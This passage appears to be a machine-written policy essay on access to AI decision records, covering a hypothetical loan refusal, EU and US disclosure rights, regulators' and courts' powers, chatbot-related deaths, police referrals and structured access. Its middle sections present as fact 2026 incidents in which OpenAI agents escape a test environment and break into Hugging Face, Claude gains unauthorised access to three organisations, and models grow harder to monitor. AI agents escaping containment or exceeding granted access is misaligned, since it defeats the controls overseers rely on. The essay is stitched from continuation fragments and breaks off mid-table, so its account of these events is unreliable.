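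It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Union's published text, in a version that predates the July amendment, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The amendment didn't change Article 86, and Steptoe notes that any dates the amendment doesn't address stay the same. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and a lender can argue that a right concerning high-risk systems has no effect until those rules apply. Reyes probably can't rely on Article 86 for a refusal in November 2026, and later applicants might not be able to either, because of the exemption for systems already in service.

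The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the right to explanation to be read generously. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the Act, such as missing human oversight or biased data, because otherwise their right to complain to a regulator is of little use. BEUC also wants operators to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

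The first of these goes further than the text. A lender can describe the agent's role and the main elements of the decision without mentioning its training data, and may not know that the data is biased. An individual also can't detect most discrimination from one file. BEUC's proposal for automatic explanations seems more useful, since it would reach people who don't know they can ask.

### Notices in the United States

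American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can request them. This applies whether a person, a formula or an AI agent made the decision. If the lender relied on a credit report, another law entitles the applicant to the credit score used, the main factors that lowered it and a free copy of the report. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the bureau's guidance.

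The reasons can be very short. One option on the official sample form is "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be true of Reyes, but she would learn nothing about the €400 from it.

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions in September 2025 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses will have to notify people before using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, such as one about a job, housing or credit. People will be able to ask about the technology's logic and how the business used its output in their case, and in many cases they will be able to opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, so they do not apply when a reviewer understands the output and has real authority to change the decision. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by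 a federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender holds on an applicant, so the rules should help job applicants rejected by an employer's software much more than borrowers.

| Law | Does it apply if a person confirms the refusal? | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, copy of data | Yes | Data and score, normally within a month of asking |
| GDPR, explanation | Only if the review was a formality or the score was decisive | How the system used the data |
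| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, probably not before December 2027 |
| US credit law | Yes | The main reasons, without proof that AI was involved |
| California's rules | Not if the review is genuine | The logic and the outcome, though most loan data are exempt |

### The trace, the score or a reason?

The CJEU's suggestion of saying what would have changed the result matches an idea from computer science called a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without opening up the model. The lender looks for the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval:

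$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.60$$

Here *x* is the real application, *x′* is an altered one, *f* gives the score and *d* measures how different the two applications are.

Suppose the scoring program multiplies the odds of default by 2.25 for every ten percentage points of income spent on debt payments. Reyes's score of 0.62 corresponds to odds of 1.63, and the limit of 0.60 to odds of 1.50. To reach the limit, her debt payments would have to fall from 38% of income to about 37%. Reyes could pay €26 less a month on her debts, or the lender could count another €70 a month as income.

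Both statements are accurate, and the lender decides which one to send by choosing *d*. If it tells Reyes to cut her payments by €26, she gets clear, practical advice but doesn't learn about the mistake. If it says €70 more in income would have been enough, she will probably ask what happened to the €400. Counting all of it would have lowered her score to about 0.52.

| What the lender sends | Can Reyes act on it? | Would she notice the missing €400? |
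|---|---|---|
| "High debt relative to income" | Only roughly | No |
| A score of 0.62 against a limit of 0.60 | No, though she learns that it was close | No |
| "Approved if payments were €26 lower" | Yes | No |
| "We counted your income as €2,500" | Yes | Yes |
| The full trace | Yes | Yes, with the agent's stated reason |

A list of the facts the lender used, with their values, is most useful to most people, along with one or two changes that would have altered the result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports this approach because it requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used. The lender can send the list without the trace, and there is little risk that it will help someone copy or game the system.

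Some evidence suggests that people can use such a list effectively. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with help. About a quarter found errors that might affect their scores, and four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report. They did this without the scoring formula. But a credit report mostly contains factual claims that someone can show to be wrong, such as a debt that belongs to another person. Whether money from a sister counts as income is a matter of policy, so Reyes might find the omission, complain and still lose.

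The trace is worth the effort of obtaining if the list doesn't explain the result, or if Reyes suspects that the agent considered something it shouldn't have. For example, she might want to know whether the payments to the physiotherapy clinic affected the result. According to the trace, the agent ignored them, but a trace can leave out a real influence. An authority that can rerun the file without the clinic payments would give her a better answer than the trace.

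### Several people in one log

M. Reyes has the same right of access as Dana Reyes, so she can ask the lender what it holds about her. One line of the trace falls under both rights. The answer to M. Reyes should include the €400 and the guess that she is Dana's sister, but not Dana's salary, clinic payments or refusal. The lender would first have to find the data about her, which may be difficult if it files everything under the applicant.

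Under the GDPR, a copy must not harm the rights of others. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU repeated that this can't justify withholding everything, and that controllers should look for a way to share the data that respects those rights. Here, Dana already knows who sent the money, so removing M. Reyes's name from Dana's copy would protect nobody. If the €400 had come from a stranger who had overpaid for a second-hand bicycle, the lender could give the amount and date and leave out the name.

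The two could also want conflicting things. M. Reyes might ask the lender to erase her data while Dana needs the same line to contest the refusal. The GDPR lets a controller keep data that someone needs for a legal claim, so the lender could keep the line until the dispute ends.

The reviewer, employee u-305, also has rights that can limit what Dana learns. In a 2023 case, a customer of a Finnish bank asked which employees had looked at his data. The CJEU held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but generally not who they were, unless he needed their names to use his rights effectively and the bank took the employees' own rights into account. Dana could therefore ask when and why the review took place, and perhaps how long it took (38 seconds), but generally not who carried it out.

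### After a death

The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, but it lets member states set their own rules. Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots show how uneven access can be after a user dies.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and according to their *First Amended Complaint*, they learned of the conversations only because they searched his devices after he died. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

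Where the complaint gives these figures, it credits them to OpenAI's monitoring but doesn't explain how the family's lawyers got them. They were already in the original complaint of August 2025, quoted at length in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), so they can't have come from evidence that OpenAI handed over in response to that suit. The complaint names OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can use to score text and images, so the lawyers may have run the saved chats through it themselves. If they did, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but only OpenAI's own logs could show what its systems recorded at the time and whether anyone looked.

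A single score can also mislead. Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for his suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The tool apparently judged the picture without considering the months of messages before it. A family that obtained only that score could have concluded there had been no warning.

In testimony to the US Senate, Adam's father objected that OpenAI flagged such messages internally but didn't call parents (Raine, 2025). Later that month, the company introduced parental controls that can alert parents to signs of acute distress. These alerts let parents act without seeing a teenager's conversations, although a mistaken alert could expose something private to a parent who reacts badly.

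According to The Independent, OpenAI didn't dispute that the quoted chats were real but said they lacked the full context. It later gave the court the transcripts under seal and wrote that the original complaint had included only selected portions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the full history showed ChatGPT directing Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A chatbot can recommend help and later say something dangerous, so both sides' claims can be true. Because the family had the chats, they could at least argue about what the chats meant.

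Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in 2025. Her estate's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Fortune (2025) reports the estate's complaint that OpenAI declined to provide the full chat history. Fox News noted that the chats already public contained no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother.

OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful, because the conversations were Soelberg's and the request came from someone else's estate. But OpenAI is also the defendant, and it would decide what its opponent could see before the opponent sued. An independent person could instead read the chats in private and pass on only the relevant parts, which would keep the rest private without leaving the choice to OpenAI.

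Courts can also make a dead user's chats public. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the unsealing of the ChatGPT conversations of the teenager who carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law. Guidance on making weapons and some identifying details will stay sealed.

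### How often people use these rights

Good figures on requests for explanations are scarce. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about two-thirds of people in the EU had heard of their right of access, but fewer than one in five said they had used it. About four in ten had heard of a right to have a say in automated decisions.

Companies' answers vary a great deal. Dexe, Franke, Söderlund and colleagues had customers ask 26 insurers in five EU countries how they set premiums, and in 2022 reported shortcomings and omissions in the replies. They suggested that differences between the language versions of the GDPR might partly explain this. The CJEU has since held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the various meanings of "meaningful information" in those versions complement each other, so an explanation has to be both understandable and useful.

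Regulators have a somewhat better impression of compliance. In 2024 European data protection authorities examined how 1,185 organisations handled access requests, and two-thirds of the authorities rated it average to high. But much of the review relied on questionnaires, and an organisation can describe a good procedure without following it. The review also covered access requests in general, which are easier to meet than requests to explain an automated decision.

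In 2019 the researcher James Pavur asked companies for his fiancée's data in her name, with her consent. Of the 83 companies that held data about her, 24% sent it without checking who was asking. If Reyes's lender did the same, anyone who knew her name and address could get her bank statements.

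## What regulators, courts and police can demand

Dana Reyes can ask only about her own file, but public authorities can demand records about every applicant and punish a company that refuses. They do this through three channels, and a rule that works well for one can work badly for another.

| Channel | What starts it | Who decides what to hand over | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision | The regulator's own schedule | The regulator | Officials with a duty of secrecy |
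| Investigation after an incident | A company's report, a complaint or the news | The regulator | Officials and experts they appoint |
| Compelled evidence | A lawsuit or a suspected crime | Usually a judge | Opposing lawyers or police, sometimes the public |

Outside researchers have a comparable right only against very large online platforms and search engines, under the EU's Digital Services Act.

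### What a supervisor can get from a lender

The AI Act generally leaves regulated lenders to the authorities that already supervise them, so a financial supervisor would handle the Reyes case. Under Article 21, the supervisor can make a reasoned request for the documents that show the system complies, and for the automatic logs if the provider controls them. Article 74 also gives it full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after it has exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

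Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, have a separate right under Article 77 to get documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documentation doesn't show whether the lender discriminated, they can ask the market surveillance authority, here the financial supervisor, to organise a test of the system.

Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. Companies must still give evidence in criminal cases.

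None of these articles mentions reasoning traces, and the lender may never have received them from the developer. Under Article 75, a supervisor who can't finish an investigation without information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office has up to 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant, and the developer may have deleted the trace by then.

Supervisors haven't used these powers on lenders, because the duties they would enforce don't start until December 2027. Only eight member states had told the European Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. For now, a data protection authority is a better route for Reyes. The GDPR already lets the authority demand any personal data and information it needs from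 the lender, including the log.

### What the AI Office can get from a developer

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A full case would go roughly as follows:

1. The Commission requests documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that it can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.
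2. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. If the information isn't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
4. The Commission issues a decision that sets out what access the developer must give and by when.
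5. Officials or independent experts test the model.
6. If the Commission plans a fine, it sends preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets broad terms for the fourth step. Access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Officials can ask to inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and to have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation doesn't mention reasoning traces, but a developer whose staff can read raw traces would struggle to argue that the Commission isn't entitled to read them too.

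The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the developer from preparing for the tests, but it also removes an independent record of how officials used their very powerful access.

Developers get some protection in return. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security, and the developer can object to an expert who isn't independent. When a developer under investigation asks to see the evidence, the Commission normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass it on to the developer. This lets a rival or customer give evidence without revealing its secrets to the developer.

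### How the EU has used these powers

So far the Commission has asked companies for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30.

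In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI described with GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces.

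A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December it had still "only sent requests for information", though formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So nobody has yet tested the July regulation's employee-level access against a developer that resists.

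The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned this. If the exemption covers internal testing, the AI Office could lose access when developers are testing their models' most dangerous abilities.

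The duty to report incidents has similar gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office of that breach. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, and that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to be reportable.

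### Why California received no mandatory report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced models. It relies on companies to report on themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must also report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

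*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the narrow, four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Why the breach fell outside it |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
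| A catastrophic risk causes harm (the law defines such a risk as one of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | The damage was nowhere near this scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | It happened during a security evaluation |

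The last row is the most debatable. A test of hacking skill isn't obviously a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, and agents that break out of a test environment do suggest a higher risk. But a developer can easily read the exception as covering a hacking test, and the developer is the first to judge whether to report.

Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had proposed a broader duty in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

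A much lower threshold could swamp the state's staff. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour across the leading developers. The state could require prompt reports of any unauthorised access to an outside system and a monthly count of lesser incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, also treats sorting incident reports as one of California's main decisions and says the state needs enough information about serious incidents.

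New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline and a different kind of regulator.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

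New York amended its act to follow California's definitions closely, so a faster deadline probably wouldn't have produced a report on Hugging Face. Neither law gives officials a general right to open a developer's logs or query its models. California's attorney general would have to use ordinary investigative powers or sue.

The public will learn even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials can pass the reports to the legislature, the federal government or other agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text on CounselStack. The first annual summary for the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That summary could leave out the best-known incident of 2026, because OpenAI had no duty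 to report it.

### The federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. Three of its four triggers for a report don't require any harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The act would also create a public register of large developers and have Congress's auditors report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill in September that would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Companies could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

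Both are still bills, and either will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027. In the meantime, members of Congress can send companies questions, as members of a Senate subcommittee did when they wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. A company doesn't have to answer such a letter, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

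### What bank supervision can teach

Bank supervisors monitor banks without waiting for an incident. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, embeds a team within every major bank in the city. One commenter suggested copying this approach when NTIA asked for views on access to AI systems, and NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) cites it as a possible model for auditors. Examiners who follow one bank all year learn who makes its decisions and which documents to ask for. The Commission's access under Article 92, by contrast, lasts only as long as an evaluation.

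US law gives banks a reason to be open with examiners. Regulators treat examination findings as confidential supervisory information that belongs to the agency, and a bank generally can't publish it without permission. Freedom of information law exempts examination reports from disclosure. A bank that shows its supervisor a privileged legal memo can still withhold the memo from everyone else, including people suing the bank. An AI developer has no equivalent general protection in the US, so its lawyers have good reason to worry that a frank answer to an official will be used against it in a lawsuit.

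But secrecy can hide the supervisor's own failures. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, and depositors couldn't see them. The Federal Reserve's review found that examiners were slow to see how serious the problems were and then didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough.

The same could happen to loan applicants. An examiner might find that agents at 200 lenders ignore family support and tell the lenders to stop. Future applicants would benefit, but Reyes might never hear about the finding or be able to use it in court. A rule for AI could protect candid answers and commercial details while requiring a company to notify anyone harmed by a confirmed fault.

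### Twenty million conversations

Judges can order much wider disclosure than most regulators have sought. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. That duty ended in September. The publishers asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million chats, and it offered a random sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats related to the claims. It argued that 99.99% of the sampled chats had nothing to do with the case and that handing over the whole sample would violate its users' privacy.

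Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The judges found that even chats without copied articles were relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. They considered privacy but thought it was protected well enough, because the sample was a tiny fraction of the total, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted who could see the chats. Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's comparison of the chats to secretly recorded phone calls, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

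Suppose one conversation in 10,000 reproduces part of a publisher's article. A sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 2,000 such cases, with a typical chance error of about 45, or 2%. A sample of one million would contain about 100, with an error of about 10, or 10%. The smaller sample is probably accurate enough for estimating how often ChatGPT copies articles. The larger one helps more if each publisher has to find copies of its own articles, since those may be very rare.

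OpenAI could also have counted the irrelevant chats without handing them over, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search. The court protected users mainly by controlling who could read the chats, which is far safer than relying on removing names, as AOL did. The users had no practical say, and someone who told ChatGPT about an illness in 2023 has probably never learned whether that conversation is in the sample.

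European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to software sold after 9 December 2026, will let judges order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. The directive covers injury, including psychological harm, and damage to property and data, so it could help a family suing over a chatbot but not an applicant refused a loan.

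### Tumbler Ridge and the police

Police can get records by demanding them or because a company volunteers them. American police normally need a warrant for the content of stored messages. Since August 2026, EU authorities have also been able to send production orders directly to many online services in other member states. The service has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. It is not fully settled how far these rules apply to chatbots. A company that sees a danger first has a harder problem, because the police don't yet know to ask for records.

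In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police. It later said the chats hadn't met its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

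After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, OpenAI lowered the threshold. It said it could now refer someone who hadn't named a target, a method or a time, and that it would have referred this account under the new policy. It also set up a direct contact with Canadian police. OpenAI admitted that the attacker had opened a second account after the company closed the first. Altman apologised to the town in April, and families of the victims have sued.

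It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI should report every flagged account. But attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them will commit a serious attack in the next year. A detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.01% of everyone else. The odds that a flagged user is an attacker are:

$$\frac{100}{799{,}999{,}900} \times \frac{0.90}{0.0001} \approx \frac{1}{889}$$

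The detector produces about 80,000 false alarms, many of them presumably from novelists, gamers and people who are angry but would never hurt anyone. Trained staff can then review the flagged chats. The table is based on two assumed thresholds. The loose one keeps 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, and the strict one keeps 20% and 0.05%.

| Which accounts the company refers | Attackers referred | Others referred | Chance that a referral is right | Attackers missed |
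|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 90 | 80,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Those that meet a loose threshold | 72 | 800 | 8% | 28 |
| Those that meet a strict threshold | 18 | 40 | 31% | 82 |

These figures are invented to illustrate a real trade-off. Whether the loose threshold is better depends largely on what police do with a referral. Eleven unnecessary phone calls for every attacker identified might be acceptable, but eleven armed raids would not be. Even with a referral, police may be unable to prevent the attack. And if people believe that a chatbot reports violent thoughts, some who might have been talked out of such thoughts will stop mentioning them.

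Police may know things that make a warning much more useful. Officers had visited the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. Suppose police have a list of 10,000 people with such a history, one of whom will commit an attack. Even if false alarms are ten times as common in this group, a flagged person on the list has about an 8% chance of being the attacker, before any employee has read the chats. This is a reason to send police a short warning that they can check against their own records, and to release the full conversation only if a judge approves. It doesn't justify a live feed of everyone's chats, which would give police tens of thousands more false alarms and a detailed record of people's private lives.

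Under its changed policy, OpenAI still sets the threshold for referring users. The company could lower the threshold after a shooting and raise it again after an innocent user sues. A law could at least set the threshold and require companies to publish how many people they refer and how many referrals prove justified.

### How much should the state see?

Only a state can compel every developer to answer the same questions, compare the answers and take a dangerous model off the market. Without such powers, outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to reveal. Even the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach took place on terms agreed with OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues add that governments need evidence now to avoid writing bad rules later, since a law could entrench the wrong practices if passed too early or leave people unprotected if passed too late.

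But a right of access is worth little without staff who can use it. An official who receives a model's weights but can't run the model takes on a serious security risk with no benefit. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

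Sensitive information can leak even from experienced regulators. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, disclosed that intruders had got into its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back what they sent it electronically. A theft of model weights would be worse than a theft of bank reports, because the thief would have the model itself and no regulator could get it back. Officials who need to test weights should therefore usually do so on the developer's premises.

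Governments could also use chatbot logs against their opponents. In a leak investigation that began in 2017, the US Justice Department obtained phone and email records of two members of Congress and dozens of congressional staff. Its inspector general later found no evidence of political motives among the career prosecutors but warned that the practice could discourage Congress from overseeing the government. Those records mostly showed who had contacted whom, while chatbot logs would show what people had asked about their health, politics and plans. Supervisors can check most safety claims without these logs, so the case for wide access to models and test results is much stronger than the case for wide access to users' conversations.

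A government that buys a developer's models also has mixed motives. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official who depends on a model may prefer not to find a fault that would take it out of service. The government could also threaten a difficult supplier with a long investigation, or pass what its inspectors learn to the people negotiating the next contract. Giving supervision to an agency that buys no AI, and barring it from sharing its files with agencies that do, would reduce these risks. The supervisor would still answer to the same government, so courts and legislators would need the power to check how it used its access.

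## Ways to open records without handing them over

An official who tests a model's weights at the developer's offices can learn what the model does without taking a copy. This is an example of structured access, which lets someone run agreed checks without holding the model or the raw records. The same idea can work for loan files and chat logs.

### How the idea developed

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers prevent misuse of AI by keeping a model's files on their own servers and letting people use the model remotely. Developers who publish the files can't take them back or stop people from passing them on. Under the proposal, use controls would limit who could use the model and for what, and other controls would stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or copying the model.

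Shevlane contrasted this with structured transparency, which controls what people can find out. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Structured transparency usually suits someone checking Dana Reyes's refusal, because they need an answer about the file and don't need the agent itself.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers need.

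| Form of access | What a researcher can do | Who relied on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts and see answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Nearly everyone |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Alignment researchers, in almost 75% of their papers |
| Inspecting | Look at weights and activations | Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside |
| Modifying | Change activations while the model runs | Interpretability researchers |
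| Background information | Learn how the developer trained the model, or compare related models | Alignment and evaluation researchers |

None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a developer's online interface, and only 1 of 18 academic papers used a model its authors could access internally. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they took on. Bucknall and Trager recommended an interface for researchers that would show token probabilities, allow fine-tuning and keep old versions of a model available.

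Developers have since built parts of this, mostly as pilots. Some parts give access to models and others to records of their use.

### Secure rooms

Auditors can come to a secure room to read the records, which stay where they are. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual desktop on a separate network, with no clipboard, external drives or screen capture, and a log of everything the auditor does. For the most sensitive material, the auditor would have to work at the developer's headquarters. An auditor could read Reyes's reasoning trace there, write down that the agent ignored regular support from a relative, and leave without a copy of anyone's bank statements.

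Auditors who read records in a locked room will still remember them, so they also need to sign a confidentiality agreement. The company could also watch which files an auditor opens and prepare for the next visit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want secure environments that stop the company from observing or influencing tests. Someone also has to check the auditor's notes for secrets before the notes leave the room, and that person could remove an embarrassing finding unless the agreement forbids it.

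An auditor working in a secure room also can't confirm that the material there matches the system in use. From 2010, security-cleared engineers examined Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury, England. Huawei funded the centre, and British officials later oversaw it through a board. In 2018 the board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the engineers couldn't confirm that the code they examined was the code running in British networks. Reyes's auditor would have the same problem if the developer had replaced the model since November.

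### Sending the question to the records

An auditor can also send a program to whoever holds the records. The holder reads the program, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, lets auditors submit such programs and holders approve and run them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines PySyft with other privacy technologies.

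Suppose the lender refused 9,000 people in November. The auditor's program adds regular payments from relatives to each person's income, recalculates the scores and counts how many fall to 0.60 or below. The lender returns only that count, 212. The auditor learns that the rule about family support matters without seeing M. Reyes's name.

The lender has to read the auditor's program first because a dishonest auditor could hide names in an innocent-looking result. But this review also lets the lender reject awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. The lender could also falsify the answers by altering its files before running the program, and Goyal and colleagues found falsified answers hard to detect from predictions alone.

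Exact counts can expose people even if everyone is honest. Suppose the auditor asks how many people the lender refused in November, and the answer is 9,000. If the auditor asks again but leaves out anyone who applied at 10:14 on 12 November, and the answer is 8,999, the auditor knows that the lender refused Reyes.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to each answer. The formal requirement compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A method *M* satisfies it if, for every set of possible results *S*:

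$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives more privacy. With *ε* = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Reyes's record in the data as without it.

One person changes a count by at most one. The lender can therefore meet the requirement by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/*ε*. The chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is:

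$$P(|\text{noise}| > t) = e^{-\varepsilon t}$$

For *ε* = 1 and *t* = 3, this is about 5%.

| True count | Range of 95% of answers, *ε* = 1 | Range of 95% of answers, *ε* = 0.1 |
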